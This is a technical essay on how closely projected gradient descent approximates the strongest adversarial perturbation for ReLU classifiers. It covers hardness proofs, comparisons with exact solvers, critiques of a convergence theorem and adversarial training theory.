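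Approximation is feasible in low dimensions when all output weights are positive, but not when their signs are mixed. The sums of the weight vectors with coefficients between 0 and 1 form a polytope called a zonotope. If all output weights are positive and x = 0, the strongest attack points to the zonotope's corner furthest from the origin. Froese and colleagues cite several papers from 2026 which prove that finding this corner exactly is also W[1]-hard in d. However, they give a randomised algorithm that approximates the corner's distance from the origin in a time whose polynomial degree does not grow with d.

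*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) considers a different problem, finding the distance to the nearest adversarial example. It measures distance by the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. The paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this distance to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. The proof uses networks that encode the problem of covering a set with as few given subsets as possible. Each input switches one subset on, and the output turns positive only when every element is covered. This requires neurons that compute maxima and minima of other neurons, so the proof does not apply to networks with one hidden layer.

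All these results concern the worst case. They show that hard weights exist, and say nothing about how often training produces them.

### Cases with an exact solution

In some special cases we can find the strongest attack whatever the remaining weights are. In the simplest case, all output weights are positive or zero. Since the ReLU is convex, f is then convex too, and an attacker who wants to lower f faces a convex problem, in which every local minimum is global. By symmetry, the same is true for an attacker who wants to raise f when all output weights are negative or zero. For the network in the Max-Cut example and the two-neuron network from the previous section, finding the strongest attack is easy when the attacker wants to lower f but hard when the attacker wants to raise it.

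In the convex case, kinks still make PGD jump back and forth, but the standard analysis bounds the error. If the gradient of f is never longer than G and PGD starts from zero, then after T steps of suitable size, the lowest value of f it has found is within εG/√T of the minimum. With ε = 1 and 10,000 steps, the error is at most G/100. Random networks are far from this convex case because their signs are mixed.

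The strongest perturbation can also be found when the input dimension is low. The kinks of m neurons divide a d-dimensional space into at most about mᵈ regions, and f is affine on each of them. Froese and colleagues list all the regions, solve a linear program on each and keep the best result. For the Euclidean ball, each linear program becomes minimising an affine function over a piece of the ball, which is a convex problem and also easy. With two inputs and 1,000 neurons, there are at most about 500,000 regions, which a computer can handle. With 784 inputs and 10,000 neurons, the bound is 10³¹³⁶. The hardness result implies that no method can do fundamentally better than this for all weights.

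Only the kinks that cross the ball divide it into regions, and k kinks create at most 2ᵏ regions. In a random network with 10,000 neurons, a ball of radius 0.001 meets about eight kinks on average. Eight kinks create at most 256 regions, so an exact search takes little compute. At radius 1, about 6,800 kinks cross the ball. Sälzer and Lange prove the corresponding result for verification, which takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded.

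The measurements in *Reluplex* show how quickly the running time can rise. Katz and colleagues applied their exact solver to a deeper collision-avoidance network for aircraft, with 300 ReLU neurons, and allowed each input coordinate to change by at most a fixed amount. For one test input, proving that no such change alters the network's advice took 6 seconds with a limit of 0.01, 221 seconds with 0.025 and more than four hours with 0.1.

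### One gradient step with arbitrary weights

For larger balls, we can at least bound how much an attack falls short of the optimum. The following derivation is elementary and covers every ReLU or leaky ReLU network with one hidden layer. Suppose the attacker wants to lower f, and compare f with its tangent at the input,

A(δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

A neuron's activation differs from its tangent at x only if the perturbation moves the input across the neuron's kink. If the activation has slope α on the negative side, it then exceeds the tangent by (1 − α)|wᵣ·(x + δ)|, which is at most (1 − α)(ε‖wᵣ‖ − |wᵣ·x|) on the ball. Let K be the sum of these bounds, each multiplied by |aᵣ|, over all neurons whose kinks cross the ball.

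Let δ₁ be the gradient step of length ε from the centre, which minimises the tangent, and let δ* be the strongest attack. Neurons with positive output weights can only push f above the tangent, and those with negative output weights can only push it below. So f(δ₁) is above A(δ₁) by at most the positive neurons' share of K, and f(δ*) is below A(δ*) by at most the negative neurons' share. Since A(δ₁) ≤ A(δ*), adding the two gives

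f(δ₁) ≤ f(δ*) + K.

Anyone who knows the weights can compute K without searching the ball. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, only one kink crosses the ball, and K = ½ · (1 − 0.1) = 0.45. A single gradient step actually falls short by 0.068.

For wide networks, K is usually much too large to give a useful bound. In a random ReLU network, K is about 0.4√m ε² when ε is small, while the attack changes the output by about 0.7ε. With 10,000 neurons, K stays below 10% of that change only up to a radius of about 0.0018, where about 14 kinks cross the ball. At radius 1, K is about 37. K adds up the effects of all the kinks because a bound for all weights must cover cases where they don't cancel.

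### A convergence theorem for leaky ReLU

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) prove a convergence guarantee for PGD on leaky ReLU networks of any width and with any hidden weights. To their knowledge, it is the first result of its kind. The guarantee assumes that a sufficiently strong attack exists, and this assumption is very restrictive.

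Their labels y are 1 and −1, so the network is right when z = y f is positive, and the attacker wants to make z as low as possible. The usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). Mianjy and Arora instead let PGD maximise the reflected loss

−log(1 + e^z).

They argue that maximising the usual loss need not produce a classification error, because that loss is an upper bound on the error. The reflected loss is a lower bound. It is also concave in z, which their proof uses.

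Both losses fall as z rises, so for a two-class network they have the same local and global maxima on the ball. Reflection therefore can't remove a spurious minimum of F, but it does change the length of PGD's steps. At z = 5, where the network is confidently right, the usual loss multiplies the gradient of f by 0.007 and the reflected loss multiplies it by 0.993. At z = −5 the two factors are swapped. With the reflected loss, PGD moves quickly until the label flips and then slows down. Mianjy and Arora also report experiments in which the reflected loss makes some attacks stronger.

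#### The theorem and its proof

Every output weight is κ or −κ, and ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared hidden weights. The product G = κ√m‖W‖_F is an upper bound on the length of ∇f, which the paper derives by adding up the lengths of all the neurons' contributions. Write z* for the value of y f under the strongest attack. In this notation, the theorem requires

z* ≤ −2(1 − α)εG.

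The paper states this as a condition on β = −z*/‖W‖_F, the margin of the attack after the hidden weights have been rescaled to total length 1. The margin must be at least 2ε(1 − α)κ√m. PGD starts from zero with a step size η of at most 1/G², and the attack is the best point it visits in T steps. The theorem then says that the value z of y f at this point satisfies

1/(1 + e^(z*)) ≤ 2/(1 + e^z) + 4ε²/(ηT).

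The proof tracks the distance from PGD's current point to the strongest attack. Because the loss is concave in z, each step reduces this distance as long as the tangent of f at the current point predicts a low enough value at the strongest attack. This prediction differs from f's true value only because of neurons whose kinks lie between the two points. If the points are at most ε apart, the error is at most (1 − α)εG, which the condition limits to half of |z*|. The tangent therefore predicts at least half the strongest attack's margin at every step.

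However, two points in the ball can be up to 2ε apart, and the paper's proof uses the limit ε without explaining why. The limit can be justified because PGD starts at the centre, where its distance from the strongest attack is at most ε. While that distance stays at most ε, the prediction is good enough for the next step to reduce the distance further, unless PGD has already reached the guaranteed value. This argument doesn't work for a random start, which could be almost 2ε from the strongest attack and would require a condition twice as strong.

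#### When the condition can hold

The paper's bound on the gradient limits when the theorem applies. The following checks are derived from the paper's formulas but do not appear in it. Since the norm of ∇f is at most G, no perturbation in the ball can change the output by more than εG. If the network classifies the input correctly, y f starts above zero, so z* is above −εG. The condition requires z* to be at most −2(1 − α)εG. Both can hold only if 2(1 − α) < 1, so α must be greater than 1/2.

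This excludes the ReLU, where α = 0, and leaky ReLUs with common slopes such as 0.01. For these activations, the theorem covers only inputs that the network already misclassifies without any attack. One of the paper's corollaries allows an arbitrarily small margin β by making the output weights smaller. This does not help, because it reduces the required margin and the margin that an attack can achieve by the same factor.

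For wide random networks, the slope α must be even closer to 1. With κ = 1/√m and weight vectors of length about 1, G is about √m, but the gradient is much shorter because the neurons' contributions point in different directions. For d = 784 and m = 10,000, G is about 100, while the gradient cannot be much longer than 4.6 anywhere and typically has length about 1. A correctly classified input can then meet the condition only if α is above about 0.977, and typically only if α is above about 0.995, so the network must be almost linear.

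#### What the theorem certifies

Even where the condition holds, the theorem's final inequality does not prove that PGD finds an adversarial example. The label has flipped exactly when 1/(1 + e^z) is above 1/2. After infinitely many steps, the inequality guarantees only that this value is at least half of 1/(1 + e^(z*)), and this lower bound is always less than 1/2. If z* = −2, the inequality still allows z = 0.24, where the network classifies the input correctly.

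An earlier inequality in the proof is stronger. In the limit of many steps, it gives

log(1 + e^z) ≤ 2 log(1 + e^(z*/2)), or equivalently e^z ≤ 2e^(z*/2) + e^(z*).

If z* is below 2 log(√2 − 1), about −1.76, the right-hand side of the last expression is below 1, so the label flips. For z* = −2, the bound guarantees that z is at most −0.14. When z* is very negative, the upper bound on z is close to z*/2 + log 2, so PGD achieves at least roughly half the strongest attack's margin. Neither inequality shows that PGD reaches the global minimum.

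The bound for a single gradient step gives a better guarantee under the same condition. The attacker lowers y f, and K is at most (1 − α)εG because every output weight has size κ. The condition makes (1 − α)εG at most |z*|/2, so one gradient step of length ε from the input lowers y f to z*/2 or below, which always flips the label.

Suppose z* = −4, εG = 6 and α = 2/3, which just meet the condition. With the largest permitted step size, the stronger inequality from the proof guarantees a flipped label after 82 PGD steps, but a single full-length gradient step already reaches −2 or lower.

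So the theorem is correct once the gap in its proof is closed, but it applies only where the network is close enough to linear for one step to work. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge part of this limitation when they write that their analysis does not cover attacks that barely flip the label, except for α = 1, where the network is linear. They do not mention the restriction on α for correctly classified inputs, which also applies to their theorem about adversarial training. The paper's page in the conference proceedings lists a supplement but no correction.

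## How close does projected gradient descent come on trained networks?

Trained weights are neither random nor designed to defeat PGD, so theory alone can't tell us how well PGD does on them. If an experiment with another attack finds a stronger perturbation in the same ball, we know that PGD missed the strongest one. To learn how far PGD fell short, we need an exact solver, which either finds the strongest perturbation or proves that no perturbation in the ball changes the label.

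### A trained network on which PGD barely moves

Mianjy and Arora trained two-layer networks with 100 ReLU neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then attacked them on the 2,115 test images of these digits. They ran each attack with both the usual cross-entropy loss and the reflected loss from their convergence theorem, which changes only the length of the gradient. The table gives the average error rates over ten runs for networks without adversarial training. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats the sign step of FGSM.

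| Attack | Norm and radius | Error, usual loss | Error, reflected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Maximum, 0.1 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| BIM | Maximum, 0.1 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| PGD | Maximum, 0.1 | 3.3% | 28.6% |
| PGD | Euclidean, 2 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

The network misclassified about 6 images after Euclidean PGD with the usual loss and about 540 after Euclidean PGD with the reflected loss. Ordinary PGD therefore missed a successful attack on at least a quarter of the images. The true fraction may be higher, because the reflected version is also only a local search.

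The likely cause is a vanishing loss derivative. If z is again the output times the label, the usual loss multiplies the gradient of the output by 1/(1 + e^z), which is tiny when z is large. Training probably makes z large for most images, because zeros and ones are easy to separate and cross-entropy keeps falling as z grows, even after every training image is classified correctly.

This can slow PGD down enough that it misses an attack that would succeed. During training, Mianjy and Arora use a step size of 10 for the first ten steps of an attack and then multiply it by 0.2 every ten steps, so the step sizes add up to at most 125. Suppose they used the same schedule for testing, on an image with z = 9.5 and a network whose output has a constant gradient of length 5. The strongest attack of length 2 lowers z by 10, to −0.5, and flips the predicted label. But the loss derivative at the start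 is 0.000075, so the first PGD step has length 0.004. By the end of the schedule, PGD has moved about 0.05 and z is still about 9.2. With the reflected loss, the first step has length 50, and projecting it back to length 2 gives exactly the strongest attack.

In the calculation above, PGD fails at an ordinary point inside the ball, where the gradient points the right way and a long enough step solves the problem. Longer steps don't help at a spurious local minimum on the sphere, because the projection cancels every step. The loss stops changing visibly in both cases, so someone who watches only the loss could easily confuse them. The largest first-order gain still available, ε‖∇F‖ + δ·∇F, is also only 0.00075 at the start of this run, so the search looks as if it has converged.

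The results for the maximum norm support this explanation. A sign step ignores the length of the gradient, so FGSM and BIM take the same steps with either loss, and their error rates agree across the two losses. PGD's error rate changes with the loss, which suggests that this version of PGD used the gradient's actual length. With the usual loss, a single FGSM step found about seven times as many errors as the whole PGD run. Spurious minima probably don't explain this gap, because BIM searches the same ball with the same loss and finds the most errors.

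Adversarial training reduces the gap but doesn't remove it. On networks that Mianjy and Arora trained against ordinary Euclidean PGD, that attack found errors on 0.2% of the test images, while the reflected version found errors on 3.4%.

Deng and colleagues also saw PGD slow down during adversarial training. They trained the convolutional network from their MNIST experiment on 200 images, with the inputs scaled down to 0.1. At different stages of training, they repeated their test of how easily PGD leaves a local maximum of F, where the attack is weakest. PGD still left the maximum easily after a few epochs (passes through the training data), but had much more difficulty after many, and the effect was stronger for larger inputs.

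They expected some slowing, because the derivative of the loss shrinks as training drives the loss towards zero. Their choice of starting point makes this worse, because they start PGD where the attack is weakest, which is where the network fits the label best and the derivative is smallest. They also expect the landscape to become more complicated during training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Dividing each gradient by its length would help separate them. If PGD then left the maximum quickly even after many epochs, the small derivative would be the main obstacle.

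### Comparisons with exact solvers

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared PGD with an exact solver on trained ReLU networks. Their solver first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for the input v of each neuron over the whole ball. If u is at most zero, the neuron is always off, and if l is at least zero, it is always on. Otherwise a kink may cross the ball, and the solver adds a variable a that must be either 0 or 1. The neuron's output h then has to satisfy

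h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ ua, h ≤ v − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces h to equal v, so these constraints describe the ReLU exactly. The solver searches through the combinations of zeros and ones and uses linear programming to rule out many of them at once. In the earlier two-neuron example, only the second neuron can switch, so the solver can find the global maximum by comparing the best attack with that neuron off to the best attack with it on.

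All of the group's comparisons with PGD use the maximum norm, which suits the method because the norm's ball has flat sides. The most relevant network has one hidden layer of 500 ReLU neurons and was trained with a method designed to make it provably robust. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD found errors on 11.51% of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and the solver found errors on 14.36%.

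The true error rate for this network is unknown, because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on many images. The solver proved all but 30.81% of the images robust, so the error rate is at most 30.81%. The method used to train the network also certifies 372 of the images on which the solver ran out of time, which lowers this bound to 27.09%. PGD therefore missed errors on at least 285 images and at most 1,558. That is at least 28 missed flips per thousand images, compared with the earlier heuristic estimate of fewer than one per thousand inputs for random two-layer ReLU networks with a Euclidean ball. However, the two cases differ in the norm as well as the weights.

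These error rates include images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The next table subtracts them, so its percentages count only images whose label an attack flips. The last column shows the share of the solver's known flips that PGD missed.

| Network tested by Tjeng and colleagues | Radius, maximum norm | Flipped by PGD | Flipped by solver | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 500 neurons | 0.1 | 7.3% | At least 10.2% | At least 28% |
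| Two hidden layers, 200 neurons each | 0.1 | 5.0% | 5.7% | 12% |
| Small convolutional network | 0.1 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 11% |
| Same design, trained for 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.3% | 6.5% | 18% |
| Same design, trained for 0.3 | 0.3 | 11.3% | 14.4% | 21% |
| Same design, trained for 0.4 | 0.4 | 13.1% | 22.9% | 43% |

In every row but the first, the solver reached a definite answer for every image, so the figures are exact. The largest gap is at radius 0.4, where PGD found a total error of 39.22% and the true total error was 48.98%. PGD missed a larger share of flips at larger radii, but the network also differs at each radius, so differences in the weights may explain part of the trend.

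Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD is far more likely to fail to find an adversarial example when the nearest one is almost at the edge of the ball. This fits the earlier argument that falling slightly short of the best attack matters only for inputs that the best attack barely flips. The number of missed flips therefore depends on both how good the search is and how many images have their nearest adversarial example close to the edge.

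The exact figures may overstate how well PGD does. The solver finishes quickly when few neurons can switch within the ball, and PGD probably has an easier job then too, because there are fewer kinks. In the network with two hidden layers, about 55 of the 400 neurons could switch for a typical image, and the solver took 4 seconds on average. In the network with one hidden layer, 298 of the 500 could switch, and the solver averaged 312 seconds even with the time limit. That network also has the highest share of missed flips at radius 0.1.

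In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured distances instead of error rates. For each of 10 MNIST images, they looked for the smallest change that produces each of the 9 wrong labels. They compared the Reluplex solver with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradient descent to minimise the size of the change plus a penalty for not reaching the chosen label. This attack is closely related to PGD but is not the same search. Their network had three hidden layers with 24 neurons each.

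Under the maximum norm, the solver finished on 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the average true minimum was 0.038. The true minimum was smaller than the attack's distance by an average of about 12%. After adversarial training, the solver finished on 81 cases, and the average gap was again about 12%. In many cases, however, the gap was 30% or 40%. For images of the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, it ranged from 21% to 47%.

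Carlini and colleagues traced these failures to local minima. When they moved the image a small step towards the true nearest adversarial example and started gradient descent there, it found that example. When started from the original image, gradient descent had initially moved away from that example. So the starting point was the problem here, unlike in the experiment with zeros and ones.

Both comparisons date from 2017, and today's attacks may come closer to the exact answer. Neither comparison covers Euclidean balls. Weng and colleagues note that Reluplex can't easily handle norms other than the maximum norm, apart from an extension to the sum of absolute changes. The most direct test of whether PGD finds the strongest perturbation would be to compare its result with the exact Euclidean answer on a trained two-layer network.

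When a network has more than two classes, the perturbation with the highest loss need not change the label. PGD can therefore miss a flip that the solvers find, because it searches for a high loss while they search for a wrong label. Mianjy and Arora give an example in which the network returns its input, (3, 2, 1), and the largest output determines the class. Each coordinate must change by less than 0.51, and the whole perturbation may have length at most 0.7078. The perturbation (−0.501, 0.5, 0) is just enough to make the second class win. But the cross-entropy loss is highest near (−0.51, 0.475, 0.123), which gives the outputs (2.49, 2.475, 1.123), so the first class still wins. This perturbation uses part of its length to raise the third output, which increases the loss but doesn't help flip the label. Even a perfect search for the highest loss would miss the flip. Some of the misses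 in the table above could have this cause, because those networks distinguish ten digits.

### When the verifier causes the gap

Many papers compare PGD with an incomplete verifier, which proves robustness for some images but can't settle others. This is faster than exact search, but it leaves some images that PGD fails to attack and the verifier fails to prove robust. For each of these, either PGD missed an attack or there is none and the verifier couldn't prove it.

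Verifiers often loosen the ReLU constraints by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the whole problem into a linear program. Suppose a neuron's input lies between −1 and 1. If the input is 0, the true output is 0, but with a = 0.5 the relaxed constraints allow any output from 0 to 0.5. The verifier must then rule out combinations of outputs that the network can never produce. Each neuron that can switch adds some of this slack, which passes from layer to layer in deeper networks.

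Tjeng and colleagues knew the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, so they could measure how far certified distances fell short of it. Under the maximum norm, the best incomplete verifier they tested certified less than half of the true distance. A network robust up to 0.1 would thus get a certificate only up to about 0.05, even if PGD had found the nearest example exactly.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports gaps of about this size. For ten MNIST images and the maximum norm, the certified distances were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances PGD found, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. Solving the relaxed problem more accurately did not close the gap. For networks trained with a certification method, the factor was below 1.5. Since slack alone can account for a factor of 2, we can't infer from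 these ratios how much PGD missed. But the gaps were similar on networks with random weights, where there is some theoretical reason to expect gradient attacks to do well, so much of the gap probably comes from the verifier.

### What many restarts can show

Evaluators often run PGD from many random starting points and keep the best result, which can only improve the attack. In low dimensions it can help a lot, as in the two-neuron example. Mądry's group found that the local maxima of the loss that PGD reaches from different starts have very similar values. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that PGD is reliable enough for adversarial training, and suggest that the local maxima are closer together in a smaller ball.

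Similar losses across random starts are reassuring if one of them is the global maximum, but all of the starts may fall short of it, as they do on the ten-dimensional cube from the Max-Cut example. A typical run there reaches 73% of the global maximum. The cube has so many edges that chance variations mostly average out, and the share of edges a run cuts has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Almost all of 100,000 random starts would therefore end between 71% and 75% of the global maximum. A histogram of their losses would show one narrow peak with no outliers, although an attack at least a third stronger exists in the same ball.

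Runs also agree closely when vanishing derivatives keep them all from making progress. Suppose the image with z = 9.5 has 784 pixels. A random start in the ball of radius 2 changes z by only about 0.36, because the displacement is almost perpendicular to the gradient. After PGD, most runs end with z between 8.7 and 9.7, where the loss is between 0.00006 and 0.00017. The strongest attack has a loss of 0.97.

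If a fraction p of starting points leads to the best attack, then n independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After 20 failed starts, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 14%, and after 1,000 that it is below 0.3%. These bounds are useful in two dimensions, where the regions that lead to different minima tend to be large, but with hundreds of pixels, the region that leads to the best attack may take up a far smaller share of the ball.

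When Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem, a small step in the right direction was enough for their attack to find the nearest adversarial example, but random steps before the descent did not help significantly. With 784 pixels, a random step typically moves only 1/28 of its length along any given direction, so it is unlikely to go far enough in the right one. Starting points from another attack or a similar network may therefore help more than additional random ones.

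### How the step rule changes the search

The theorems about PGD mostly assume that each step is proportional to the gradient, but attacks under the maximum norm usually use only the gradient's sign. Sign steps make sense for an affine function, because the strongest attack changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient at that pixel, and one step can find it. The size of a sign step also doesn't depend on the size of the loss derivative, which explains why BIM did so much better than PGD on the digits 0 and 1.

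But sign steps lack the usual guarantee of convergence. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that the sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value. A sign step of size η is therefore a gradient step with step size η/|gᵢ| in coordinate i, where gᵢ is that coordinate of the gradient. Coordinates with small gradients get very large step sizes, so the search can fail to converge to the optimum even when the problem is convex.

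A two-layer ReLU network with four neurons is enough to show this. Let

f(z) = |z₁ − z₂| + ½|z₁ + z₂|

at x = (0.5, 0.3), and let the attacker lower the output by changing each coordinate by at most 0.5. The function is convex, and its minimum is 0, at the input (0, 0), which the attacker can reach. At the start f is 0.6 and the gradient is (1.5, −0.5). A sign step lowers z₁ and raises z₂ by the same amount, so their sum stays at 0.8. The search moves to (0.4, 0.4) and then jumps back and forth around this point, with an output of at least 0.4 however small the steps are. Ordinary gradient steps lower z₁ by more than they raise z₂. The sum shrinks with every step, and with small enough steps the search gets close to the minimum.

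Tao and colleagues note that sign steps can converge if the function is smooth enough, which a ReLU network is not at its kinks. They also show that dividing each coordinate of the gradient by the root mean square of all its values so far, instead of by the size of its current value alone, gives AdaGrad, which is guaranteed to converge on convex problems. Their own method, AdaMI, also averages over earlier steps and has a similar guarantee. Their experiments use the maximum norm and mainly test how often an adversarial example for one network also fools another, so they don't show whether AdaMI comes closer to the strongest attack on the network it searches.

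For the Euclidean norm, an attacker can divide the loss gradient by its length. This removes the loss derivative but keeps the direction, so the search does not get stuck as it does in the four-neuron example. With two classes, the usual loss and the reflected loss then give the same steps. Normalised steps would probably have removed most of the gap between 0.3% and 25.6% in Mianjy and Arora's experiment, though they did not report testing this.

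PGD can fail even with normalised steps. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They rewarded the network for guessing the right class instead of fitting it to the labels directly. They then attacked it using Euclidean PGD with a radius of 7 and 250 normalised steps of length 0.3. The network still classified about 56% of the images correctly, compared with 5% for a network with the same design and ordinary training.

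Most of this apparent robustness came from PGD's failure to find successful perturbations that existed. When Zou and colleagues attacked the ordinary network and tested the reward-trained one on the resulting images, the reward-trained network's accuracy fell to 8.29%. In the same set of tests, running PGD directly on the reward-trained network left 49% of the images correctly classified. If both attacks used the same radius, as the set-up suggests, PGD missed a successful perturbation for at least 40% of the images. This comparison doesn't require an exact solver, because the images from the other network are examples of the perturbations PGD missed.

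Zou and colleagues attribute the failure to gradients that are small and unstable in direction. Small gradients can't have shortened the steps, because their formula for PGD divides each gradient by its length. The 250 steps add up to a path of length 75, more than ten times the radius. Unstable directions are the better explanation. On the ordinary network, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the steps pointed roughly the same way. On the reward-trained network, the similarity was about −0.2, so successive steps partly undid each other.

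Zou and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Its version of PGD, which adapts the step size, left the reward-trained network with an accuracy of 16.71% and the ordinary one with 15.42%, so the large difference between them almost disappeared. These figures are not directly comparable with those for plain PGD. AutoAttack left the ordinary network with a higher accuracy than plain PGD did, which suggests that it used a smaller radius or a different norm.

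## Does adversarial training need the global minimum?

In the comparisons with an exact solver, PGD missed between 11% and 43% of the flips that the solver found. Adversarial training with PGD still produces networks that are much harder to attack, because training only requires a good direction in which to change the weights. An evaluator, however, needs to know how much damage the strongest attack does.

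### The gradient of the worst case

Write θ for all the weights of a network and h(θ, δ) for its loss on one training example under the perturbation δ. The robust loss is

R(θ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of h(θ, δ).

Gradient descent on R looks awkward because the worst δ changes whenever θ does. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, shows that we can ignore this change. If h has a continuous gradient in θ, then R changes in the direction v at the rate

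max over all worst perturbations δ* of v · ∇h(θ, δ*), where ∇ is the gradient in θ.

If there is only one worst perturbation, δ*, this gives ∇R(θ) = ∇h(θ, δ*). Training can find δ*, treat it as fixed and take an ordinary gradient step. So when the small-ball theorem guarantees that F has a single minimum, PGD run to convergence gives the exact training gradient.

The loss of a ReLU network also has kinks as a function of the weights, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version for non-smooth functions that meet a regularity condition, but it still requires a globally worst perturbation. The paper illustrates why with a single ReLU neuron, f(z) = max(0, θz), with input 0, label 0 and perturbations δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the robust loss is 1, reached at δ = 1, where a gradient descent step shrinks θ. But δ = 0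 is also stationary, and the gradient with respect to θ is zero there, so training stops if the attack returns that point.

PGD doesn't move if it starts at zero. It also doesn't move from a negative start, because the neuron is off, but it reaches δ = 1 from any positive start. A random start therefore gives a useful training step half the time, which is enough for training to make progress.

A spurious minimum of F usually gives a non-zero training gradient, and Mądry and colleagues argue that this gradient is useful. Such a minimum is a local maximum of the loss, so it is the global maximum over some smaller set of perturbations around it. By Danskin's theorem applied to that set, the training step lowers the loss against an attacker confined to it. However, the step might not weaken a stronger attack elsewhere in the ball, and might even strengthen it.

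### When several perturbations are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues also state a corollary of Danskin's theorem that covers ties between worst perturbations. It says that a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the robust loss, provided the gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is false. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives a counterexample with the loss h(θ, δ) = θδ and δ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss, so all of them are worst perturbations. The gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is 1, and a step against it makes θ negative, which raises the robust loss.

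That refutes the corollary, but θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no step could have helped. The same failure can occur where improvement is possible, as in the linear model f(z) = θ·z with θ = (1, 1), input (1, 0), label 1 and ε = 1/√2. The model fits the label exactly, and its output over the ball ranges from 0 to 2. The two worst perturbations are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), each with a squared loss of 1. The gradients of the loss with respect to θ are (3, 1) at the first and (−1, 1) at the second.

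With step size 0.1, a step against either gradient alone raises the robust loss from 1 to about 1.22. Averaging the two gradients gives (1, 1), and a step against that leaves the robust loss at 1. But weighting the first gradient by 1/4 and the second by 3/4 gives (0, 1), and a step against that lowers the robust loss to 0.905.

With the squared loss, we should expect such ties once a nearly affine network fits its labels, because raising or lowering the output by the same amount then increases the loss equally. With two classes and cross-entropy, a tie requires the output itself to have two equally low minima or two equally high maxima.

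An exact tie is rare, but a near-tie causes almost the same problem. If the label in the example is 0.99 instead of 1, the first perturbation is the only worst one, and its gradient is exactly the gradient of the robust loss. But any step size above about 0.02 still raises the robust loss, because the second perturbation becomes the worst one after the step.

Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes DDi as taking a finite set of adversarial examples and looking for the weighted mixture of their gradients that best approximates the direction of steepest descent. In the example, two perturbations are enough to find (0, 1).

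*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that, in experiments on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. The networks in these experiments had smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network. With ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD did better, which the paper says current theory can't explain.

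Cevher also presents evidence that near-ties are common. Perturbations that start from different points end up far apart but have similar losses. This suggests that there are often several strong attacks to train against at once, though it doesn't show that any of them is the worst in the ball.

A step that raises the robust loss can still bring the weights closer to the best ones. In the linear example, the best weights are (1, 0), at distance 1 from the current ones. The two steps that raised the loss shorten this distance to 0.95 and 0.91. If later steps are small enough, training can converge to the best weights even though the robust loss sometimes goes up.

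### Why wide networks can train against any attack

The reason is that the loss of a linear model is convex in its weights. Let θ° be the best weights, and let δ be any perturbation in the ball, however weak. Convexity gives

∇h(θ, δ)·(θ − θ°) ≥ h(θ, δ) − h(θ°, δ) ≥ h(θ, δ) − R(θ°).

So a small enough step against ∇h(θ, δ) brings the weights closer to θ° as long as the attack does more damage to the current weights than the strongest attack would do to the best ones. If training starts at distance D from θ°, takes T steps of size η and never meets a gradient longer than G, adding up these inequalities gives

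average loss under the attack used ≤ R(θ°) + D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

With a suitable step size, the sum of the last two terms shrinks like 1/√T. The argument comes from online learning, where a learner faces a new loss function each round, which an adversary may choose.

A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, but training can fit the data in a very wide network while changing each weight only slightly. Over such small changes, the output is almost linear in the weights. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses this to prove that adversarial training converges for any attack that stays within the allowed set. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for the ordinary two-layer ReLU network. In the table, τ is the target accuracy, D measures how far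 the weights may move from their initial values, H is the number of trained layers and n is the number of training examples.

| Result | Network | Width required | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, deep networks | ReLU, with weights projected back near their initial values | Order D⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, and at least order d² | Loss under the attack used is within τ of the best robust loss near the initial weights |
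| Gao and colleagues, two layers | Smooth activation, no projection | Order D⁴/τ² | The same |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU with biases, no projection | Polynomial in d and (n/τ)^(1/γ) | Loss under the attack used is at most τ |

The first two results compare training with the best robust network near the initial weights, but that network might be poor. For two layers, Gao and colleagues show that a good one exists if the width is large enough, under an assumption about which functions such networks can approximate. They work out the required width explicitly for the squared ReLU activation, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this width grows like 1/τ to a power proportional to d. For images with hundreds of pixels, no computer could store such a network.

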